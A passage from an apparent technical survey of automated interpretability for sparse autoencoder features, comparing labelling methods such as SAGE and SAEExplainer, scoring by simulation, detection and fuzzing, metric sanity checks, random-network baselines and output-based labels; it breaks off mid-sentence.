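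The loop can also find inputs that a label should exclude. Neuronpedia described another feature of Qwen3-4B as negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". For a Gemma 2 feature about locks in computer programs, it tested a sentence about someone turning the lock on a door and found no response. The new labels are more exact but harder to read, because they include remarks about spelling variants and weak side effects. An auditor skimming thousands of labels might not want that detail.

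Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 to write both sets of labels. Their main measure was generative accuracy. A language model writes new sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at more than half the strength of the best corpus example. Averaged over the 12 layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with SAGE's. The relative gains ranged from 29% to 458%, but the largest came from a layer where Neuronpedia's labels scored only 0.12. The correlation between real activations and those predicted from the label rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

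The smaller gain is probably the better guide to overall quality. SAGE revises its labels until texts written from them activate the feature, which is almost exactly what generative accuracy measures. A label that names only one of a feature's triggers can get a perfect score on that measure. Each turn of the loop also uses at least 26,500 tokens, so a single turn for every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would take at least 434 million.

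Another way to expose a bad label is to choose harder counterexamples. The label "medical texts" would do well for the hospital feature if the non-activating texts were about football and cooking, but badly if they were about pharmacies. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) therefore uses sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. It also replaces the single-sentence label with a structured one made of components, and refines it step by step in a tree of alternatives. The paper reports that the structured format and the tree both improve the labels, and that the closer counterexamples reveal biases in existing methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* similarly tests labels on texts that activate a different feature with a similar decoder direction.

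In a follow-up, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test features that researchers have labeled as "reasoning". Features usually get this label because they are more active on reasoning than on other text, but the difference could come from typical words such as "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues insert tokens into text to see whether the tokens activate the feature, and have a language model look for counterexamples. If a few inserted words are enough to activate a feature in text without any reasoning, the label should mention those words.

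### Training on the model's own activations

SAGE has to repeat its experiments for every feature. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, instead use the experiments to train the explainer. Like the model of Meng and colleagues, theirs reads a feature's decoder direction and first learns from Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposes several labels for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes texts from every proposal, and each label e gets the score

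s(e) = max over texts t written from e of the feature's activation on t

The researchers use direct preference optimization to train the explainer to prefer the best label over the strongest of those that scored clearly lower. This teaches it to reject labels that sound plausible but score worse. They then repeat the process with the improved explainer. One label changed from "naval ships and their specifications" to a description of how the Royal Navy built, commissioned and canceled ships, and its generative accuracy rose from 0 to 1.

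The table shows generative accuracy, averaged over the two layers tested in each model:

| Labels | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia with GPT-4o mini | 24.4% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 44.1% | 50.6% | 26.9% |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 52.7% | 31.6% |
| SAEExplainer | 50.3% | 55.4% | 40.1% |

Switching from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises the average by about 16 percentage points, and SAEExplainer adds about 6 more. Much of the weakness of the default labels therefore seems to come from the small model that wrote them. SAEExplainer's advantage is still notable because its explainers are only as large as the models they describe. But it was trained on the same kind of test, and about half of the texts written from its labels still fail. Each explainer also works only with a model whose activation vectors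 are the same length as its own.

SAEExplainer's labels are also more distinctive than Neuronpedia's default labels. On 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how often features with very different directions get similar labels was 3.7% for SAEExplainer and 15.9% for Neuronpedia. This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence on the identity claim.

Neuronpedia described a feature of Gemma 2 9B as code related to web development or programming instructions, but a text about HTML written from that label did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer corrected the label to the programming language Dart and its core library. A text written from the new label reached an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records. The old label named roughly the right subject but was much too broad.

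GPT-5 labeled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. SAEExplainer labeled the feature as responding to film titles with the word "Hates". A text with three invented titles, including "The Dog Hates Mondays", produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0. GPT-5's label apparently captured the grammar of "hates" but not the word itself. SAEExplainer's label may still be too narrow, because the text used the word only in titles. A sentence about someone who hates Mondays would show whether the word has to be in a film title.

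## Scoring a written explanation by simulation

An explainer can write a fluent label for almost any set of examples, so researchers need a way to measure how well the label fits. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the first widely used measure, the simulation score. To compute it, a language model reads the label, but not the activations, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token of a text. Most later work has replaced simulation with tests that require less compute, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have found serious problems with the usual ways of computing all these scores.

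### Explain, simulate, compare

The neurons came from GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 did both the explaining and the predicting:

1. GPT-4 saw five of the text excerpts that activated a neuron most, with the activation of each token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. In a separate run, GPT-4 acted as the simulator. It received the explanation and new excerpts without activations, and predicted an activation for every token.
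3. A program computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, pooling the tokens of all the excerpts.

With a_t for the real activation of token t, p_t for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages, the score is

r = Σ (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √(Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (p_t − p̄)²)

Doubling every prediction or adding the same amount to each leaves the correlation r unchanged, so the simulator has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

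Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a second score that Bills and colleagues considered the better standard. Ablation scoring puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

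The result is 1 if the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 if they work no better than a constant. This gives more weight to the tokens on which the neuron matters. But it requires extra runs of GPT-2, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. They also considered that GPT-4 might write explanations in a kind of code that only GPT-4 could use. As a check, they asked people to compare explanations, and people preferred those with higher scores.

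### The scores of GPT-2's neurons

Bills and colleagues explained and scored all 307,200 neurons. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused their data. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

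Some of the low scores were due to GPT-4's limitations, since people both explained and simulated neurons better than it did. But much of the problem was probably the neurons themselves, because no short explanation fits a neuron with several unrelated meanings. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching the activation space for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They alternated between writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the simulated activations. In layer 10, the directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The 0.718 is inflated because the search optimized the same score used to evaluate it, but the result was an early sign that neurons were the wrong units to label.

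The scores also depend heavily on the test text. One version used five random excerpts. The other, known as top-and-random, used five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, illustrate the problem with random text using a hypothetical feature that responds only to mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens each would contain no active token about 97% of the time, leaving the correlation undefined.

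Top-and-random text guarantees that the neuron is active somewhere, but it also raises the scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* scored SAE features both ways and found significantly lower scores on random text. The features still did better than the alternatives the paper tested, especially in early layers. The published scores for GPT-2's neurons are low even though they come from top-and-random text.

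### A label that is right half the time

EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test text has 20 tokens and "stop" occurs four times, twice after one of these contractions and twice elsewhere. The feature has an activation of 1 on the two occurrences that follow a contraction and 0 on every other token. A simulator given the label "the word stop" predicts 1 on all four occurrences.

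The label is right on two of the four tokens where it predicts activity, and on all 16 where it doesn't. When every value is 0 or 1, the correlation depends only on these counts:

r = (2 × 16 − 2 × 0) / √(4 × 2 × 18 × 16) = 32 / 48 = 0.67

The products under the root are the numbers of tokens with predicted activity (4), real activity (2), no real activity (18) and no predicted activity (16). Suppose also that one of the active cases follows "don't" and the other "won't". Three possible labels then compare as follows:

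| Label | Precision | Recall | Correlation | Correlation without the two silent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the full text, the broad label and the narrow one score about the same, and both score well below the correct label. If the test text leaves out the two silent cases, the broad label scores as well as the correct one.

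Top-and-random text tends to have this gap. The strongest excerpts contain "don't stop" and "won't stop", while five random excerpts rarely contain "stop" at all. A score of 1 then shows only that the label covers the strong cases and excludes unrelated text. Leo Gao, a researcher on the OpenAI project, found a real "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

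### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. In 2024, EleutherAI tested detection and fuzzing, two scores that take less compute. Paulo and colleagues included both among five alternatives to simulation.

In detection, a judge reads the label and a few whole texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. EleutherAI used five activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range and 20 random texts that did not activate it. Because there were 50 activating texts and only 20 inactive ones, they reported balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of activating texts the judge accepts and the share of inactive texts it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

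In fuzzing, the judge sees activating texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the label. The marks were on the active tokens in 50 of the 70 texts and on randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other 20.

EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini at July 2024 prices would cost $125 for detection or fuzzing and $4,700 for simulation. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the cheaper methods measure something similar to simulation but would often rank features differently.

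Detection discards information about which token activates the feature and how strongly. The label "negative contractions" could score fairly well for the "stop" feature, because every activating text contains "don't" or "won't". Fuzzing would expose this mistake because it marks "stop", but it also ignores activation strength. In practice, the judge in EleutherAI's tests was very bad at rejecting incorrectly marked texts, and the researchers suspected that the task was too hard for it.

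Neither score solves the problem with the label "the word stop". A judge given that label would accept every activating text and reject nearly every random one. It would also accept a mark on "stop" and reject a mark on "the". EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision. McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that detection also can't show whether the same label fits other features.

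All three scores test a label's claim about where the feature is active. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on an incoherent mixture of function words and punctuation, and that promotes "she" and "her". The label "promotes female pronouns" would be right, but it would give a judge little help in predicting where the feature is active. Labels from token projections therefore need a test of the feature's effect on the model's output, such as the intervention score, one of the five scores Paulo and colleagues used.

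Detection has nevertheless become the usual choice. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score used in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, as the share of texts that the judge classifies correctly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied the same kind of score to a new type of language model designed to have readable neurons. GPT-4o mini labeled 100 neurons, then used each label to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron; ten did and ten did not. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same prediction error.

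### Which scores notice a wrong label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such measures in one framework, NeuronEval, which describes every evaluation with two lists of numbers. The first list gives the neuron's activation on each input, and the second gives the degree to which the label's concept is present in that input. The values in the second list can come from people, a labeled dataset or a language model. The score is a function of the two lists, so researchers can study that function separately from the rest of the pipeline.

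The introductory example is a neuron that is active on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a feature responds to pets, the label "animal" has the same recall as "pet", and the labels "dog" and "cat" have the same precision as "pet". The Jaccard index is highest only for the correct label. A survey that shows people the feature's strongest examples and asks whether the label fits them measures only recall, so it can't detect a label that is too broad.

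Two sanity checks turn this example into a general test. Both start from a correct label and damage it:

- The missing-labels test removes the concept from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds the concept to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A reliable measure should give the damaged label a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this on real neurons and probes from vision and language models, and also on ideal neurons that match a concept exactly. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives the results for real neurons:

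| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Correlation on top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Jaccard index | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |

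Five measures passed: correlation, the Jaccard index, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarizes precision at every level of recall). Detection studies usually report accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen active input ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one), and all three failed.

The failures come mostly from rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and a label covers those 100 plus another 100. Half of the label's positive predictions are wrong, and its Jaccard index is 0.5. But the extra texts are only 0.1% of the inactive ones, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. The correlation over all the texts falls much further, from 1 to 0.71.

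Top-and-random sampling removes this advantage of the correlation. In a test set of 25 activating texts and 25 random ones, the random half will contain none of the extra texts about 97% of the time, and the label will then get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues found nearly the same results when they replaced the random extra inputs with a real broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", so the failure doesn't depend on the extra inputs being random. The problem also affects some early SAE results, because Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used a rank correlation on top-and-random text.

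In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known meanings, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They scored every neuron with every label and checked how reliably the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0, ordinary correlation reached 0.88 and the top-and-random version of correlation reached 0.66.

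The correlation that Bills and colleagues chose is therefore a good measure, but the usual way of choosing the texts undermines it. Using only random text is impractical for rare features because a reliable score would need a very large sample. Adding close counterexamples, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi do, addresses the problem with fewer texts.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

A high score should at least require the judge to read the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this with simple rules that ignore both the label and the words of the text. Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for a GPT-2 model use 17-token excerpts, and in almost all of them the feature activates most strongly on the middle token. A rule that says "correct" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 across 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the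 language models used as judges.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the incorrect marks were instead in random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer be clearly better than the judges. But another rule only counts the marks, so it doesn't depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969. It works because the incorrectly marked texts had more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

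The test data from OpenAI have a similar weakness. For each neuron, the five excerpts with the highest activations come first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for the rest had an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. The rule doesn't identify which word activates the neuron, but the score is calculated over all the tokens together, so any prediction that separates active excerpts from inactive ones scores higher.

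A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is poor evidence for a label if a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher. These results don't show that the judges relied on such shortcuts, though. GPT-4 had no information about the order of the excerpts, and in the few fuzzing items where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the judges rarely followed it. Chen also found no proof that such cues change the ranking of features.

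A simple control is to give the judge the label of a different feature. Chen did this on 64-token excerpts cut at random positions, so the active token could be anywhere. Llama 3.1 8B had an average simulation score of 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with the wrong ones. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 and 0.013. These scores are lower than many published ones, but they clearly depend on the labels. Chen recommends reporting the best label-free rule next to every score, along with the correlation within excerpts, which the order of the excerpts can't inflate.

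To measure how unstable the scores of individual features are, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the conditions change, and near 0 if the scores are mostly noise. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, they found:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
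|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The random choice of activating examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the label, with the same meaning | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Simulation and detection scores were fairly stable when only the wording changed, as they should be, but fuzzing scores weren't. For simulation, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. A small difference in average score between two SAEs is therefore weak evidence that one has clearer features.

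### Random networks and random features

Researchers have also used these scores to argue that SAEs find concepts a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that argument on models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of similar size. They trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and randomized models. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE and judged the labels by fuzzing.

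In the larger models, the scores for trained and randomized networks were similar. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector in a trained model with fresh random numbers, so that even the same word had a different vector each time. The control's scores were near chance.

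Randomized networks may score well because they still turn the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "stop", and an explainer can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features of the randomized networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens, whereas those of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The explanations may well describe correctly when the features activate, but their high scores don't show that the network learned the concept or uses it.

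A participant in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* summarized replies from other interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who reportedly considered the result valid but thought the scoring pipeline partly explained it. This supports the main conclusion of Heap and colleagues, who criticize the use of average scores as proof and accept that some SAE features reflect learned computation.

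Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE. In one version, they froze the encoder rows at their random starting values, and in another they froze the decoder directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

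They labeled 200 features per SAE for Gemma 2 2B and measured detection accuracy for each on 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. The normal SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, so severely restricting what the SAE can learn hardly changes this score. But the soft-frozen SAE is far from random. Its encoder was trained as usual, and a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so a stricter restriction does lower the score.

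Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They suggest that a new SAE should clearly outperform such baselines before its scores count as evidence of learned features. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) propose measuring feature interpretability without writing labels, because a low score for a label can mean either an unclear feature or a poor explainer.

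### Simulation for images and vocabulary labels

Simulation also works for vision models if another model can estimate how well a label fits an image. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and adjusted its output to give the probability that an image contains a concept. This probability is the simulated activation, and the score is again either its correlation with the real activations or an ablation score.

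The researchers wanted a test that covers the whole activation range because the strongest examples account for little of a neuron's effect. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they switched off one neuron at a time and measured the change in the classifier's performance on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

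A single word rarely predicts a neuron's whole range of activations, so Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. With the explanation "3 × dog + 1 × pet", a picture that certainly shows a dog gets a simulated activation of 4, and a picture of a cat gets 1. Earlier methods did poorly in simulation, and these explanations had ablation scores more than three times as high. A weighted sum can fit the activations more closely than a single word can, but the scores come from images not used to fit the weights.

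CLIP-Dissect, one of the earlier methods, takes its labels from a word list. The same test could be applied to labels from any other vocabulary lookup. It would check them against the feature's activations, which Discover-then-Name does not do. Suppose 1,000 images include ten arch bridges and ten suspension bridges, and a feature is active only on the arch bridges. With a perfect simulator, the label "arch bridge" would score 1 and "bridge" 0.70. "Prague" would probably score close to zero, even though it was the nearest word on one of the lists.

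Oikarinen and Weng say the simulator should be a different model from the one that chose the label, because otherwise the same error can affect both the label and the simulation and still produce a high score. SigLIP is separate from CLIP but similar to it, so a word that both models associate with the wrong images could still score highly.

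## Token lookup and activating examples compared on the same features

Activating examples are evidence of what activates a feature, while token projections are evidence of how it affects the model's output, so a fair comparison needs the same features and a separate test for each. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them this way on about 12,000 features and neurons. They labeled each one from its activating examples, from its token projection, and with TokenChange, which increases the feature's activation and records how the token scores change.

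### Three methods and one explainer

The models were Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. For the Instruct model, the researchers used 80 ordinary neurons per layer. For the other three, they drew 40 features at random from each SAE at each layer. Some of these SAEs decompose the residual stream, the running activation vector that every layer adds to, and others decompose the output of the MLPs, the parts of the layers that process each token separately.

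GPT-4o mini wrote the labels for all three methods, so a better explainer can't account for the differences. For activating examples, the researchers mostly used labels that Neuronpedia had already published. As a check, they generated new labels for 1,080 features, and these did about as well on the input test: 48% of the new labels passed, compared with 46% of the published ones.

They also combined the methods in two ways. First, they gave the explainer the activating examples and the token lists together to produce a single label. Second, they joined the finished labels from the separate methods.

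### The input test and the output test

For the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. A program ran all ten through the model and recorded the feature's highest activation in each sentence. The label passed if

average over the activating sentences > average over the neutral sentences

If the activations are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0 for the first five sentences and zero for the rest, the averages are 1.2 and 0, and the label passes. A useless label rarely passes for a sparse feature, because both averages will usually be zero. But a neuron has a nonzero activation on nearly every token, so even a useless label would pass about half the time. The input scores of neurons therefore can't be compared with those of SAE features.

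For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens while the researchers held the feature's activation at a fixed value. They used two positive and two negative values for each prompt, which gave 12 short texts. To make the steering similarly strong for every feature, they chose values that changed the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then read the label and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

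One feature was labeled "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With its activation raised, the model continued "I think" with a complaint about an epidemic of flies in restaurants. At negative values, it produced text about software development and film sequels. SAE activations are never negative in normal use, so half of the texts in each set come from an artificial state and may make the right set harder to recognize. Stronger steering gave similar scores on 800 features but worse text. For example, a feature for buying things made the model repeat "purchase" over and over.

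### Results by method

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed, averaged over layers. "All three" means a single label written from all the evidence together.

| Features | Test | Activating examples | Token projection | TokenChange | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, residual stream | input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 2, MLP | input | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 |
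| Llama 3.1, residual stream | input | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1, MLP | input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2, residual stream | output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 2, MLP | output | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1, residual stream | output | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1, MLP | output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 |

Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points. The rows for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1's residual stream come from Wizwand's *Input-based feature description evaluation on Gemma-2 Residual SAE features* and its companion pages on the same benchmark website.

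Activating examples did better than either token method on every input test, including those for GPT-2 and for the Instruct model's neurons (85.6%, compared with 71.2% for projection). Results on the output test were more mixed. Projection clearly beat activating examples for Gemma 2's residual stream and for the neurons (45.8%, compared with 36.9%), but did clearly worse for Llama 3.1's residual stream. TokenChange never did clearly worse than activating examples. Across all seven groups of features, activating examples led projection by an average of 22 points on the input test. On the output test, they trailed projection by an average of only 2 points and TokenChange by 3.

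*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the team's blog post, overstates the results for projection when it says that both token methods consistently outperform activating examples on the output test. The real differences may still be larger than the scores suggest, because noise in the test moves every method's score toward one third. For the MLP features of Gemma 2 and GPT-2, labels from activating examples scored about the same as guessing.

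### Why combined labels do well

Labels written from all the evidence together scored higher than labels written from activating examples alone on every input test in the table, and at least as high on every output test. Adding the TokenChange tokens to the activating examples raised the input score for Gemma 2's residual stream from 56.6% to 67.0%. It is less obvious why the tokens a feature promotes should help to describe its inputs than why they should help to describe its effect.

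Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer label gives Gemini more chances to write a sentence with an activating token. If so, part of the gain comes from how the test works, since one such sentence is usually enough to pass. The combined labels also came from a different prompt, and the researchers found that prompt wording affected their results.

Joining the finished labels gave the highest output scores for all the features in the table, up to 75.4% for Llama 3.1's residual stream. But it reduced the input score for Gemma 2's MLP features to 31.6%, compared with 50.4% for activating examples alone. Presumably the judge in the output test needs only one of the joined labels to match, whereas in the input test the other labels make Gemini less likely to use the correct one.

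Neurons were an exception. Projection alone did better than every combination on the output test. The best labels on the input test came from Transluce, a research lab that writes several labels from activating examples and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. These labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time but the output test only 39.0% of the time. Selecting labels by simulation therefore improves the description of a neuron's inputs much more than the description of its effect.

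Labels from projections did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved in later layers. MLP features were harder to recognize from steered text than residual-stream features in all three models with SAEs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because MLPs change the residual stream only gradually. That can't be the whole explanation, because the steering strengths were set to change the next-token probabilities by the same amount for every feature.

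### What a passing label can still get wrong

The input test can rule out labels that are entirely wrong, but it is too lenient to distinguish a good label from one that is too broad or too narrow. Gemini was told to use the words of the label literally and to make the neutral sentences completely unrelated. For a feature that responds to hospitals, the label "medical texts" would probably pass, because at least one of five medical sentences is likely to mention a hospital and none of the neutral ones would. The narrower label "emergency rooms" would pass too.

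Some of the failures on the input test may also be due to the feature rather than a bad label. Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write texts similar to a feature's activating examples, without using a label. Many features that looked interpretable did not respond reliably to these texts.

In the output test, the researchers had three graduate students do the judge's task for 100 features. GPT-4o mini did better than the students, so the steered texts are probably a bigger source of noise than the judge. Separately, six graduate students rated labels for 100 Gemma 2 features. They preferred labels from activating examples for describing inputs, labels from projection for describing effects, and the combined label for describing both, although projection's advantage was smaller than expected. The input ratings may be biased toward activating examples, because the students compared the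 labels from that method with the same data the explainer had used to write them.

### Two labels side by side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the labels from activating examples and from projection by hand for 100 Gemma 2 features, half from the MLPs and half from the residual stream. They found four kinds of relation:

- in 41% of cases, the two labels were similar;
- in 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together;
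- in 23%, the projection gave a more abstract version of the concept in the examples;
- in 13%, they had no clear relation.

One feature with complementary labels is active on "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes "week", "day" and "year". Either label alone, "political events" or "units of time", would be puzzling, but together they suggest phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day".

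The business feature that promotes "war", as in "trade war", works the same way. A label for it can pass one test and fail the other. If the label were "war", Gemini would probably write sentences about battles, which might not activate the feature. If it were "business competition", the judge might not recognize a set of steered texts about war. A label that mentions both has a reasonable chance of passing both tests.

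The explainer, GPT-4o mini, may have caused some of the unrelated pairs. For one feature, the label from the examples was about notable places, organizations and events, while the label from the projection was about self-reflection, purpose and generalization. The label from TokenChange was about the word "general", so GPT-4o mini may have given a philosophical label to a list of forms of that word.

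The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, which favors features whose inputs and effects agree. Even so, 59% of the pairs were not simply similar, which roughly fits the high share of mismatches that *From Input to Output* later found in Gemma 2 with a different method.

### Waking silent features

In some of the Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of the features were never active in Neuronpedia's data and so had no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried about 1,600 prompts on each of 1,850 such features. Gemini wrote 150 of the prompts using the labels from projection and TokenChange. The rest were random combinations of 1 to 32 tokens from the two lists.

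In the residual stream, 491 features (62%) activated on at least one prompt, compared with 85 (9.1%) in the MLPs. These percentages don't quite fit the stated design, because if half of the 1,850 features were from the residual stream, 491 would be 53%. One of the activated features, in layer 23, had a projection label about gaming and players. A line about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and steering with it made the model write about games.

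Most of the revivals are less informative. For 73% of the revived features, the successful prompt was just the marker that opens every text followed by a single token, which is an unusual input. Only 12% responded to one of Gemini's sentences. The researchers report no comparison with random tokens, which might have revived some of the same features, since each feature got 1,600 attempts and any activation above zero counted as a success.

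The experiment shows that many of these features are rare rather than dead. Neuronpedia's sample had about 3.2 million tokens, and Paulo and colleagues found that the share of silent features depends heavily on the corpus. An auditor can at least start from a projection when looking for an input that activates such a feature, and can use any input found as an activating example.

### Choosing features to steer

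A label from activating examples often leads people to steer with the wrong feature. Arad and colleagues therefore score the features themselves, without writing any labels. Their input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear among the top 20 tokens of its projection. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strong steering, and each time calculate

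P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that steering adds. The feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The feature for "hair" scored 0 and 0.81.

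Among 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few scored high on both measures. Those that did were often poor for steering because they promoted words that tend to follow the projection's top token. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

Removing features with an output score below 0.01 discarded about 60% of them and clearly increased how often steered texts contained the projected tokens. Removing the same number at random made no difference. This result is partly circular, because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. A better test is AxBench, a public benchmark that rates steered answers for the concept, for fluency and for following the instructions. Its overall score runs from 0 to 2. For Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

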